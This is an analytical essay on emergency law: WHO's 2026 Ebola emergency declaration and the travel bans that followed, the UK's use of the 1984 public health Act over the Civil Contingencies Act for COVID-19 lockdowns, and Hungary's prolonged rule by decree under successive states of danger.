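On 15 May 2026 the national laboratory of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a rare form of Ebola that has no approved vaccine or treatment. According to WHO (2026), investigators had gone to the area after reports that four health workers had died within four days. Uganda confirmed two cases on 15 and 16 May, both in people who had travelled from the DRC. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) early on 17 May.

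Tedros told reporters on 20 May that he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration. Tedros issued temporary recommendations on 22 May.

WHO declared the emergency two days after laboratory confirmation. In 2020 it took 30 days from when it first learned of the cases in Wuhan. The amendments explain little of this speed, because the 2005 text already allowed a Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee if the affected state agreed. Tedros could act alone because the DRC and Uganda cooperated. Until 2026, Directors-General had chosen to hear the experts first.

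The published reasons were also better than those of January 2020. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros addressed each of the three criteria for a PHEIC. The DRC's Ituri province had only eight confirmed cases, but it had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than officials had detected. Tedros treated this uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in 2020 uncertainty had been a reason to wait. He gave no comparable explanation of why the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. Presumably it was because the disease had reached only two countries and WHO rated the global risk as low, but he should have briefly explained the first use of a new legal category.

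A quick alarm could not make up for slow detection. Tedros said the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone identified it, and by 20 May there were almost 600 suspected cases. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) attributes part of the delay to the United States' cancellation of about 80 per cent of its foreign aid agency's global health awards, which put thousands of community health workers out of work. It is hard to say how much the cancellations mattered in Ituri, where fighting had newly displaced more than 100,000 people and would have made surveillance difficult with any budget.

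### Africa's own alarm

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can now also declare an international emergency over disease in Africa, called a public health emergency of continental security. It first did so on 13 August 2024, over mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash and was spreading from the DRC to its neighbours. WHO declared a PHEIC over the same outbreak the next day.

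The one-day gap between the declarations is too short to show that the first caused the second, particularly as Tedros had already called his committee to meet. A second body is useful because if one hesitates, as WHO did in January 2020, the other can still warn governments. A regional body may also judge an outbreak serious when it looks small from Geneva. But the two may disagree and leave governments to pick the answer they prefer. They disagreed over mpox in September 2025, when WHO ended its emergency and Africa CDC kept its own in force.

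WHO was the first to declare an emergency over Ebola. On the day of the PHEIC, Africa CDC was still consulting its experts about a continental declaration, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Africa CDC became most prominent later, as the chief critic of the travel bans.

### Entry bans and visa suspensions

WHO's first advice, on 17 May, was that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures "have no basis in science" and push people towards unmonitored crossings. The formal recommendations of 22 May, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), were milder. Tedros merely did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time", and he asked states to report any travel measure they adopted. WHO did favour restrictions at the source, with exit screening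 in affected countries and no international travel for patients or their contacts.

Several governments had already restricted entry by then, and others followed. The table draws on the Sunday Times's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), NDTV's *Ebola Outbreak Alert* and Dada's *US bars travellers from 3 African countries under renewed Ebola order* (2026).

| Government | Start in 2026 | Whom it kept out | Stated length |
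|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 May | Foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the past 21 days | 30 days, renewed repeatedly |
| Jordan | 19 May | Travellers arriving from the DRC and Uganda | None reported |
| Bahrain | 19 May | Foreigners arriving from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan | 30 days |
| Bahamas | 26 May | Residents of the same three countries | 30 days |
| Canada | 27 May | Residents of the same three countries | 90 days |
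| United Arab Emirates | 6 June | Arrivals from the same three countries; no new visas for their nationals | None reported |

South Sudan had reported no case when WHO issued its recommendations. The European Union declined to adopt travel bans. Its Health Security Committee found on 22 May that even entry screening was unnecessary, and when the United States urged European governments to impose restrictions before the football World Cup, the European Commission saw no evidence for them. The bans still affected countries that had not adopted them. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe in Uganda because other states were restricting anyone who had recently passed through the airport, including KLM's crews.

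Völkerrechtsblog argues that blanket bans are hard to reconcile with Article 43's requirement to use the mildest measure that works, since studies of past outbreaks found that travel restrictions only delay a disease's arrival for a while. It describes the American ban as based on nationality. The ban did apply only to foreigners, but it depended on where they had been in the previous 21 days, which is how long Ebola can take to cause symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issued the ban, let citizens home through designated airports, where staff checked their temperature and travel history. If that was safe enough for citizens, it is hard to see why a milder measure would not have been enough for others. The government could answer that its citizens have a right to return and that its screening capacity was limited.

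It later became stricter with citizens too. From 13 July, Americans who had been in the DRC had to spend 21 days in another country before boarding a flight home. The order against foreigners, CDC's *Order Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), as amended on 22 May, rests on the federal public health statute and lasts 30 days. According to Dada, the agency renewed the restrictions on 21 June, 13 July, 12 August, 11 September and 11 October. The 30-day limit forced officials to decide again each month, but they did not treat Uganda differently from the DRC. Uganda had detected no new case since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), yet the October order still covered people who had been there.

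allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported that Tedros had called the restrictions on Uganda unnecessary as early as June, while visiting its capital. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, asked the American health secretary in July to lift them. He said countries should not be "punished" for being open about outbreaks.

Kenya had the same experience in the autumn. It confirmed its first case on 6 October, in a man who had come from the DRC through Uganda, and notified WHO within 24 hours, according to The Standard's *Africa CDC backs Kenya's Ebola response, criticises Saudi Arabia's travel restrictions* (2026). Saudi Arabia then stopped issuing visas to Kenyans and barred anyone who had been in Kenya in the previous 21 days. All the infections belonged to a single cluster. Xinhua's *Le CDC Afrique appelle à éviter les restrictions unilatérales de voyage* (2026) reported that Kenya had nine cases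 and two deaths by early November, with none new since 19 October. Kenya's health ministry called the restrictions excessive, and Africa CDC warned that they discouraged honest reporting.

That warning is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Kenya reported at once although it had seen what happened to Uganda, but any governments that did not report are harder to count. The amendments did leave the incentive not to report as it was after Omicron, because states did not add a penalty for unjustified bans or compensation for the countries that suffer them.

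### The quarantine site in Kenya

The United States also tried to keep its own exposed citizens abroad. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the US government negotiated a quarantine facility for them on a Kenyan military base, which Americans would build and staff without involving Kenya's public health authorities. Kenya's High Court had suspended the plan by early July.

Völkerrechtsblog describes the site as an American projection of power and argues that Article 43 does not govern it, since that article concerns measures a state takes at or within its own borders. Calling the plan unilateral goes a little far, because the Kenyan government had negotiated it. But the government's consent did not settle whether the plan was lawful in Kenya, a question the court could consider and WHO could not. A suspension only stops a project while the legal dispute continues, so it is weaker evidence that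 the site was unlawful than a final judgment would be. It was still a faster check than anything in the IHR, which gave neither WHO nor the people living near the base a way to stop the plan.

### The outbreak at the end of November

The emergency continues and has grown far worse. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths in the DRC by 24 November. The country's previous largest outbreak, from 2018 to 2020, had 3,481 cases. The only Ebola epidemic larger than the current one was in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, and Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* reports that infections and deaths have risen about twice as fast as they did in the first six months of that epidemic.

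Violence and a shortage of money explain more of this than law does. WHO has verified at least 94 attacks on health care in the DRC since the declaration, according to Nigerian Tribune's *Ebola* (2026). In July, Kaseya said that health workers were following about 8,500 of the nearly 97,000 contacts they should have been monitoring. He put the cost of containing the outbreak at $1.4 billion, according to NDTV's *Ebola Travel Restrictions On Uganda Should End, Says Africa CDC*, and African countries had pledged about $110 million. The United States has since promised $375 million to the continental response plan, according to The Standard's *US tightens Ebola travel rules, pours millions Into African response*. The IHR's new financial mechanism can help find donors but cannot require them to contribute.

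Tedros has kept the PHEIC in force after each of the committee's later meetings, on 18 August and 17 November. In August he again found that the epidemic did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. He issued his latest recommendations on 25 November, calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments and for targeted checks on travellers who may have been exposed. They expire in late February 2027 unless he extends them.

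## Britain's choice of emergency laws in 2020

The WHO's declaration of an international public health emergency in January 2020 gave British ministers no powers, so they had to find them in domestic law. By late March they could choose from three statutes: the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and the new Coronavirus Act 2020. They locked England down under the 1984 Act. They never used the 2004 Act, although Parliament had passed it for national emergencies and it gave Parliament much stronger control over ministers.

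### The statute ministers passed over

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers emergencies of almost any kind. Part 2 lets ministers make emergency regulations, without asking Parliament first, for purposes such as protecting health services, transport, banks and the work of Parliament itself. The regulations can even amend other Acts. Because the powers are so broad, ministers must meet three conditions before using them, which officials call the "triple lock":

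- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. An event that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom counts as one.
- The regulations are necessary and proportionate for dealing with it.
- The need is urgent, because relying on existing legislation would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and a House that is in recess must return within five days. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, so ministers who still need them must make new ones and win another vote. Parliament can amend or cancel them at any time.

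On 27 February 2020, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that planned for emergencies, advised against relying on the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. No government had ever used them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official investigation into the pandemic, published the Secretariat's note, *Covid-19 and the Civil Contingencies Act (2004)* (2025), as evidence.

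The officials worried most about the third condition. They called a pandemic a "rising tide" event because they expected a WHO declaration or advice from the government's scientists to give them about eight weeks' notice of the peak. Under the guidance on the 2004 Act, ministers should fast-track a bill instead if there is time. A court might therefore decide that the need had not been urgent and strike down the regulations in the middle of the outbreak, which it could not do to an Act of Parliament. The officials also disliked the timetable of votes, which might force a recall of Parliament during the Easter recess, and they expected that measures lasting for months would need a bill anyway. They were already drafting one, and they kept the 2004 Act in reserve in case Parliament could not pass it.

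Ministers gave similar reasons in public. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) reports them alongside evidence from lawyers who disagreed. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, said in April 2020 that the Act was for a "bolt from the blue", not a developing threat. Lord Bethell, a junior health minister, said a year later that using it "was never possible". Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told the committee that neither the Act nor its guidance supported this explanation.

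Lord Bethell's claim goes too far. Baroness Hale and Lord Sumption, both former Supreme Court judges, did think the condition about existing legislation might be an obstacle, since the 1984 Act already offered similar powers. But in *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another* (2020), the main legal challenge to the lockdown, the Court of Appeal thought ministers apparently could have made the same rules under the 2004 Act, though it had not heard detailed argument on the point.

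Parliament required ministers to look for other powers first so that they would seldom use the strongest ones, but this condition had the perverse effect of leading them to an older Act with fewer safeguards. The condition also suits a flood or an explosion better than an epidemic, because the more warning a government has, the harder it is to prove urgency.

Devolution may have been another reason. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy, but under the 2004 Act the UK government can legislate for the whole country after consulting their governments, even if they don't consent. Aileen McHarg, a professor of public law, suggested that ministers thought a new Act fitted better with devolution.

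### The powers ministers used

The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 brought together older laws on infection. After SARS, Parliament decided that those laws were out of date, and in 2008 it amended the Act to let ministers make regulations against the spread of disease. Section 45C allows restrictions on "persons, things or premises" in response to a threat to public health, if the minister considers them proportionate. The threshold is low. According to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*, an infection that could cause "significant harm to human health" is enough, whereas the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is for a "catastrophic emergency".

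Normally a minister who wants to impose restrictions of this kind must show Parliament a draft and wait for both Houses to approve it. Under the urgent procedure in section 45R, the minister can instead declare that in his or her opinion the matter is too urgent to wait, sign the regulations, and seek approval afterwards. If either House rejects them, they end that day, but anything officials have already done under them remains valid, and the minister may make new ones. Ministers first used this procedure against COVID-19 on 10 February 2020. The regulations made that day let police detain people they reasonably believed to be infected and a risk to others (Alexandra Sinclair, 2020).

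The two Acts compare as follows.

| | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | 1984 Act, urgent procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Test of urgency | Existing law is too slow, too uncertain or too weak | The minister's opinion |
| Deadline for Parliament's approval | 7 days | 28 days |
| If Parliament is in recess | It must return within 5 days | The 28 days stop running if both Houses are away for more than 4 days |
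| Longest life of the regulations | 30 days | Whatever the minister decides |
| Can Parliament amend them? | Yes | No |

The third statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020, was the bill that officials had been drafting in February. Part of it came from draft legislation they had written after rehearsing an influenza pandemic in 2016. The government introduced the bill on 19 March, the Commons spent one day on it and the Lords two, and it became law on 25 March. It let retired doctors and nurses return to work, eased councils' duties to provide care, changed sick pay, prepared for a large number of funerals, and suspended local elections. In a UK Parliament transcript, Professor King called the Act necessary because Scotland and Northern Ireland needed new powers to make regulations, and renewing those powers every month under the 2004 Act would have been untenable.

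Yet the new Act contained no power to lock England down. It gave ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland powers equivalent to those in the 1984 Act, but in England ministers still had to rely on the 1984 Act. Policy Exchange's *Legislating for the relaxation of the lockdown* lists this among the "startling" features of the government's approach. Parliament had last considered the English power in 2008, when its members may not have imagined that a minister would use it to keep healthy people at home.

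### From the announcement to the vote

On 16 March 2020 the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and travel. Regulations closing some businesses took effect on 21 March, two days before ministers presented them to Parliament. On 23 March Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced on television that people "must stay at home". The next day Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the Commons, "These measures are not advice; they are rules", and said the police would enforce them.

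No such rules existed until 1 pm on 26 March, when Hancock made the Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020 under the urgent procedure. They forbade anyone to leave home without a reasonable excuse, such as buying necessities, exercising, or doing work that was impossible at home. They also banned public gatherings of more than two people, with exceptions for households and work, and closed most shops. Breaking the rules was a crime punishable by a fine. The regulations required Hancock to review them every 21 days and to drop any restriction that was no longer necessary. He set them to expire after six months, but could have chosen a longer period because the 1984 Act sets no limit.

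The 1984 Act allowed a fast response and did not cause the delay between the announcement and the regulations. The power to make them had existed since 2008, so drafting them a few days earlier would have closed the gap.

The 1984 Act gave Parliament much less control than the 2004 Act would have. Parliament had begun its Easter recess on 25 March, the day before Hancock signed the regulations, and did not return until 21 April. The 2004 Act would have required the Speakers to recall it within five days, but the 1984 Act paused the 28-day deadline for approval during the recess. The Commons approved the regulations on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect in England and after ministers had already amended them once. Members could not amend the regulations, and voting them down would have ended the lockdown that day.

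Later votes mattered even less. By the time Parliament debated the third set of amendments to the lockdown rules, the fourth was already in force. Tom Hickman, a public law professor and barrister, observed that nobody seemed to know what would happen if either House rejected rules that ministers had since altered. He thought this made the government's accountability to Parliament in those months "more apparent than real".

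### Hundreds of sets of rules

The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) counts 582 coronavirus-related statutory instruments that the government laid before Parliament by 3 March 2022, 30 per cent of all the instruments laid in that period. Statutory instruments are the legal form in which ministers make regulations. Ministers used powers from 140 Acts to make the coronavirus-related instruments, and made only 27 of them under the Coronavirus Act.

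Sixty-six of the coronavirus instruments were in force before Parliament saw them. Ministers signed many more into law before presenting them but delayed their start. Only 44 went through the ordinary procedure, in which both Houses approve a draft first. Ministers used the urgent power in the 1984 Act 100 times. A further 417 instruments needed no vote, although either House could have annulled them. By convention ministers lay such instruments at least 21 days before they take effect, but they broke this convention for 228 of the 417.

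Many of the instruments in these totals dealt with matters such as sick pay and business insolvency, and one let the legislatures of the Falkland Islands and St Helena meet online, so the totals alone are not evidence of abuse. The timing of particular rules is better evidence. The government first advised people to wear face coverings on 11 May 2020, then made them compulsory in one kind of place after another between June and August, using the urgent procedure each time. In September it published the "rule of six", which made it a crime for more than six people to meet, about half an hour before the rule took effect. That month it also changed the boundaries of a local lockdown around Blackburn and Bradford twice within 12 hours. It amended its rules on international travel more than 50 times before replacing them in May 2021.

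### Advice presented as law

Few people read the regulations. The public relied on press conferences and the government's website, which mixed legal duties with health advice. After the announcement of 23 March, the website told people to stay at home, keep two metres apart and wash their hands, but the lockdown regulations only ever required the first. The House of Lords Constitution Committee reported a survey by researchers at the University of York and the Nuffield Foundation, in which 94 per cent of respondents believed that deliberately coming within two metres of others was against the law.

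The police were confused too. One force threatened to search shopping baskets for non-essential items, which it had no power to do. Official guidance allowed one form of exercise a day, but the regulations set no limit. When Johnson announced in May that people could exercise as often as they wished, at least one force described this as a change in the law. On 30 July Hancock tweeted that households in parts of northern England would not be allowed to meet indoors from midnight. Derbyshire police published the ban the next day, but it did not become law until 5 August.

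The Coronavirus Act included a power to order schools to close, but in March 2020 ministers only asked them to stop teaching most pupils on their premises. The only related law was a series of notices, the first dated 30 April, that suspended the offence of failing to send a child to school. Alison Young, a Cambridge law professor, told the committee that people could not challenge such advice in court in the way they could challenge regulations. A government could therefore avoid legal scrutiny by issuing advice instead of regulations.

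Police enforced rules that did not exist, and confusion about the rules led to wrongful criminal charges. This is a stronger objection than the committee's warning that confusion might undermine compliance. The two-metre survey does not show that effect, and people who thought the advice was law may have followed it more carefully. Hickman wanted the government to state clearly which parts of its guidance were law, not to issue less of it, since most people cannot be expected to read regulations.

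### The Dolan case

Simon Dolan, a British businessman living in Monaco, challenged the lockdown together with an employee of one of his companies and a school pupil. They filed their claim on 21 May 2020. The High Court refused them permission to proceed in July, and the Court of Appeal ruled against them on 1 December.

The claimants' main argument was that Hancock had no power to make the regulations. Under the 1984 Act a magistrate can restrict the movements of a person or group who may be infected. The claimants said that ministers could go no further than that, so they could not confine a whole population. They relied on the principle of legality, a rule that courts do not read general or ambiguous words in a statute as overriding fundamental rights.

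The judges disagreed for three reasons. They thought the words of section 45C "could not be broader". They also noted that Parliament had expressly stopped ministers' regulations from directly imposing four of the measures open to magistrates, including quarantine and detention in hospital, which suggested that ministers could impose the rest. Finally, they reasoned that Parliament had changed the Act in 2008 so that ministers could respond to an epidemic like SARS, and that a power limited to individuals and small groups would not have achieved this. The judges also held that ministers were free to use section 45C even if they could have used the 2004 Act instead.

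Ministers had repealed the regulations by then, so the court refused permission on every other ground, but it still gave its opinion on those grounds. It found that the stay-at-home rule was not a deprivation of liberty, because it had many exceptions, including one for anyone with a reasonable excuse to go out. It considered the interference with private and family life justified. It also rejected the claim that the lockdown was irrational, calling the balance between health, the economy and education a matter of political judgement. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal.

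The court's reading of section 45C is persuasive, but it was not obvious to everyone beforehand. The Society of Conservative Lawyers had proposed new, retrospective legislation to put the lockdown on a sound legal basis. The court's deference to ministers is more open to criticism. It gave their judgement extra weight because Parliament had approved the regulations, though it acknowledged that the approval came weeks after they were made. Parliament also could not amend the regulations, so its approval was weak evidence that anyone had examined the details.

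The litigation was also too slow to help anyone during the first lockdown. The judges criticized the claimants for taking almost two months to file and thought a court could have decided very quickly whether the government had the power to impose the lockdown. They seem right about that, but a court would still have struggled to judge whether a particular restriction was proportionate when the rules changed every few weeks.

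### The renewal votes

The Coronavirus Act had a two-year sunset clause, which ministers could extend by six months. Ministers had to report every two months on how they were using the Act, and every six months the Commons voted on whether to keep its temporary provisions. A vote against would have given ministers 21 days to end them. The Commons voted to keep them on 30 September 2020, on 25 March 2021 and in October 2021, and most of the temporary powers had ended by the end of March 2022.

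Those regular votes could not have ended a lockdown in England, because the lockdowns were made under the 1984 Act and the votes were on a different statute.

The first vote did produce a concession. By 28 September 2020 ministers had laid 247 coronavirus instruments, many of them during the summer recess, according to the Hansard Society's *Building on the 'Brady amendment'* (2020). Sir Graham Brady, a senior Conservative MP, wanted to amend the renewal motion to demand that Parliament vote on national rules before they took effect. The Speaker did not allow a vote on his amendment, but accused the government of showing "total disregard" for the House. Hancock then promised that for significant national measures the government would consult Parliament and hold votes in advance "wherever possible".

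Ministers kept the promise for the second national lockdown, which the Commons approved on 4 November 2020, the day before it began. In December they published stricter rules for London and parts of the south and east of England an hour before the rules took effect. They laid the regulations for the third national lockdown in January 2021, the evening before it started.

### Whether speed required it

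Lord Sumption told the Constitution Committee that ministers should have given Parliament as much scrutiny as the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires, whichever statute they used. Baroness Hale also preferred that Act's protections. The committee agreed, and thought that even using the 2004 Act briefly, while Parliament passed a fuller bill, could have improved oversight. It accepted that the Act had drawbacks. Its powers are much broader than those of the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and members would have had to examine new regulations every 30 days, in a hurry or in bulk.

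Ministers answered that they had no time. Lord Bethell said that rushing the Coronavirus Bill through Parliament was "a requirement of the situation", and the committee itself had found that the bill met its criteria for fast-tracking. The same defence applies to the regulations of 26 March, because the virus was spreading fast and nobody was sure that Parliament could go on meeting.

It is less convincing about the choice of statute. A month earlier, officials had preferred a bill because Parliament could examine it beforehand and courts could not strike it down, neither of which was true of regulations under the 1984 Act. A lockdown clause for England need not have taken long to draft, as the bill already contained equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Institute for Government noted that members found time to amend the bill. With the support of 100 colleagues, the Labour MP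 Naz Shah secured a duty on councils to consider a dead person's religion before disposing of the body.

By the summer the case for urgency was even weaker. Baroness Hale pointed out that the government had had the whole first lockdown to plan how to lift restrictions, so it did not need to publish the later rules at such short notice. The Constitution Committee recommended that regulations under the 1984 Act should normally expire after three months unless both Houses renewed them, and that ministers should explain in writing each time why they needed the urgent procedure. It also wanted Parliament to see emergency bills that officials draft in advance. A joint committee had examined the 2004 Act in draft, and the Constitution Committee thought this was partly why the Act had strong safeguards. Parliament had no such chance to examine the legislation drafted after the 2016 influenza exercise.

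## Hungary's government by decree

Hungary's government declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 11 March 2020 and, except for four and a half months that year, could override Acts of Parliament by decree until 13 May 2026. From May 2022 it cited the war in Ukraine instead of the virus. In Britain, most temporary COVID-19 powers had ended by the end of March 2022. *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) found no other European country, apart from Ukraine, that had kept an emergency regime in force as continuously since the pandemic began.

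### The Authorisation Act

The Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations* lists six emergency regimes in Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, as it stood in 2020. The government used the "state of danger", which applied to natural disasters and industrial accidents that endangered life and property. The provision did not mention epidemics, so ministers had to treat the virus as a natural disaster.

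The government alone decided when a state of danger began and ended. While it lasted, ministers could issue decrees that suspended or departed from Acts of Parliament, and could restrict most fundamental rights more severely than in normal times. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2022), a human rights group in Budapest, described the two limits on these decrees. They had to concern subjects listed in the Disaster Management Act, and each lapsed after 15 days unless Parliament authorized the government to extend it, so members of Parliament would be voting on decrees they could read.

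Judit Varga, the justice minister, introduced the Authorisation Act on 20 March 2020, and Parliament passed it ten days later, according to Liberties, a European civil rights organization. Ministers could now override any Act of Parliament to protect property, legal certainty and the stability of the economy, as well as life and health. Parliament also agreed in advance to extend decrees that ministers had not yet written. Those decrees would run until the state of danger ended, and only the government could end it, so the Act had no sunset clause. It also introduced prison terms of up to five years for spreading false information about the pandemic.

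The Act alarmed critics in Hungary and abroad, some of whom compared it to the German law of 1933 that let Hitler govern without parliament. In a non-binding resolution of 17 April 2020, the European Parliament said that ruling by decree without a time limit was incompatible with European values.

The government replied that Parliament could withdraw the authorization at any time. It could also point out that neither Parliament nor the courts had closed. Parliament kept passing laws throughout the emergency, including a constitutional amendment. Gergely Gulyás, a senior minister, promised that the regime would end sooner than in most European countries.

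Much of this defence was accurate. On 18 June 2020 the government ended the state of danger, Parliament repealed the Authorisation Act, and more than 150 decrees lapsed. Any prediction that the Act would last forever was wrong, but the powers in it survived.

### From one state of danger to the next

The Transitional Act, which took effect on the day of the repeal, copied the open-ended decree power almost word for word into the Disaster Management Act. Ministers would have that power automatically whenever they next declared a state of danger. The Transitional Act also turned many of the lapsed decrees into ordinary law. Of its more than 400 sections, some expired on a fixed date and others had no end date.

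It also expanded a weaker regime, the "state of medical crisis", which the government declared at once. Decrees under it could not override Acts of Parliament or restrict rights beyond the normal constitutional limits, but ministers could renew it every six months without asking Parliament. They kept it in force until December 2022.

The government declared a second state of danger on 3 November 2020, during the second wave of infections. It declared five in all.

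| In force | Stated ground | What Parliament authorized |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March to 18 June 2020 | COVID-19 | Extension of all future decrees, with no end date |
| 3 November 2020 to 8 February 2021 | COVID-19 | Extension of future decrees for 90 days |
| 8 February 2021 to 31 May 2022 | COVID-19 | The same for 90 days, then prolonged three times |
| 25 May to 31 October 2022 | War in Ukraine | Extension of future decrees |
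| 1 November 2022 to 13 May 2026 | War in Ukraine | Extension of the state of danger itself, up to 180 days at a time |

The second Authorisation Act did have a sunset clause and expired on 8 February 2021. On 29 January, the government had issued two consecutive decrees. One ended the state of danger on 8 February, and the other declared a new state of danger from the same day and put 70 expiring decrees back into force. The new declaration restarted the constitution's 15-day period, and on the fourteenth day Parliament passed a third Authorisation Act.

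By the spring of 2022 the government had lifted most of its pandemic restrictions, but it was still using the pandemic emergency for other purposes. Horváth examined the 44 emergency decrees that the government issued in the three months after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February and found that at least two-thirds dealt with the war, for example by helping refugees find work and housing. Formally, all of them were based on the COVID-19 emergency. He does not dispute that such measures were needed, but the law allowed emergency decrees only to deal with the event that had triggered the emergency.

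On 24 May 2022 Parliament amended the constitution so that a war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. The government declared one the same day, then ended the COVID-19 emergency from 1 June. It carried 37 pandemic decrees over into the new state of danger. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), 19 of them were much older than the war and had nothing to do with it.

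A constitutional amendment that took effect on 1 November 2022 cut Hungary's six emergency regimes to three and gave the government alone the power to issue decrees in all of them. Some of the earlier regimes had given that power to the President or to a National Defence Council on which opposition parties sat. The Venice Commission reviewed the amendment in 2021 and thought that abolishing the council did not in itself breach European standards, but it was concerned that the change concentrated emergency powers in the executive.

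The new rules were stricter in that a state of danger now lasted only 30 days unless two-thirds of the members of Parliament present voted to let the government extend it. Parliament had previously had no vote on the declaration. But the rules also abolished the 15-day limit on decrees. Parliament could still repeal a decree, but it no longer had to approve any. The statute that accompanied the amendment capped each extension at 180 days but did not limit the number of extensions.

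### What the decrees were for

Horváth built a database of the 3,160 government decrees issued between 11 March 2020 and the end of 2024 and classed 1,081 as emergency decrees. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's yearly figures (2025) add up to 1,109. In Horváth's data, 455 emergency decrees together overrode parts of 224 Acts of Parliament. The Electricity Act was overridden most often, and health statutes ranked much lower.

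The government rarely gave reasons for its decrees. A ministerial rule excused it from publishing the explanatory note that normally accompanies new legislation, and Horváth found notes for only ten of the 1,081 decrees. He counted more than a hundred decrees with no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war. He did not analyse every decree in detail, so this figure is better read as a minimum.

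Some of these decrees were merely odd. Citing the pandemic, the government let local councils regulate the burning of garden waste. Citing the war, it lowered the tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27 to 5 per cent, blocked the liberalization of taxi fares in Budapest and let a Catholic diocese cut down trees to build schools.

Other decrees helped the government in disputes. In April 2020 it created a special economic zone in Göd, a town near Budapest whose council opposed a large investment by the electronics company Samsung. The decree cited jobs that the epidemic had put at risk. In February 2022 teachers' unions were planning a strike and were about to ask a court to decide which services they had to maintain during it. The government took the decision away from the court by setting the minimum services by decree, at a level so high that a lawful strike would have had little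 effect. The published note for this decree began with a complaint that left-wing unions had not gone on strike in 2010.

A January 2022 decree lifted tax secrecy so that the tax authority could write to people who were due an unusually generous refund. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán signed the letter, which went out a week before the election campaign began. In April 2023 another decree allowed authorities to hold public hearings without the public present. Residents of several towns had been using such hearings to oppose battery factories.

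*How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary* (Mészáros, 2024) argues that the government used emergencies to expand its political power. Horváth's figures support a more mixed account. Emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary ones in the first wave of the pandemic, rose again after the invasion and made up less than a fifth of the total in the last nine months of 2024, so their use broadly followed the severity of each crisis. However, the Venice Commission's general standard is that every emergency measure should be closely connected to the emergency, and decrees without that connection did not meet the standard even when the total was falling.

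### Why the safeguards did not bind

The government could say it had followed the rules. A state secretary at the justice ministry told Parliament in October 2024 that the government was responsible for judging whether an emergency existed, while Parliament provided political oversight and the Constitutional Court legal oversight. Horváth agrees that the extensions met the formal requirements, but these had little effect for three reasons.

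Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democrat ally held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so they could extend a state of danger, rewrite the emergency rules, amend the constitution and choose constitutional judges without opposition votes. A two-thirds requirement protects a minority only if the government holds fewer seats than that. Parliament could withdraw the Authorisation Act, but only with the votes of the government's own supporters. Their reasons for extending the war emergency became formulaic. Horváth compared three successive authorizing Acts and found the texts almost identical, each stating that the consequences of the war had not changed in the recent period. None included an explanation of why, after three years, Hungary could not deal with those consequences through ordinary laws, as Poland and the Baltic states did.

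Decrees let ministers change the law within days, without the debate a bill has to go through or the public consultation and explanation normally required for the government's own drafts. A defender might add that this did little harm, since the same majority would have passed the same rules as Acts. But in the teachers' dispute, a debate would at least have forced ministers to explain how a strike was connected to the virus.

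**The government made a new declaration or added a new ground each time the old one was running out.** In February 2021 it made a new declaration to restart the 15-day clock. In May 2022, when the pandemic could no longer justify its powers, it amended the constitution to add war in a neighbouring country as a ground. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, and ministers had already been issuing decrees about the war under the pandemic emergency. The list of triggers did not restrain the government, because its majority could add to it after an event had happened.

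**The courts were too slow, or the government overrode them.** Until 2011 every party in Parliament had one vote on the committee that nominated constitutional judges. The governing majority then changed the committee's make-up to match the distribution of seats, which let it nominate and elect judges alone. By 2024 it had elected every member of the court. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) adds that people can challenge a law only if it affects them, and that the court has no deadline for ruling on emergency decrees.

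Because the court had no deadline, at least three decrees expired before it reached them, and it declined to rule on them. One had given public bodies 45 days to answer freedom of information requests. The court's decision on it is dated 26 November 2020, one day after the government issued a new decree that lengthened the response time again. The new decree was among the 37 that the government later carried over into the war emergency.

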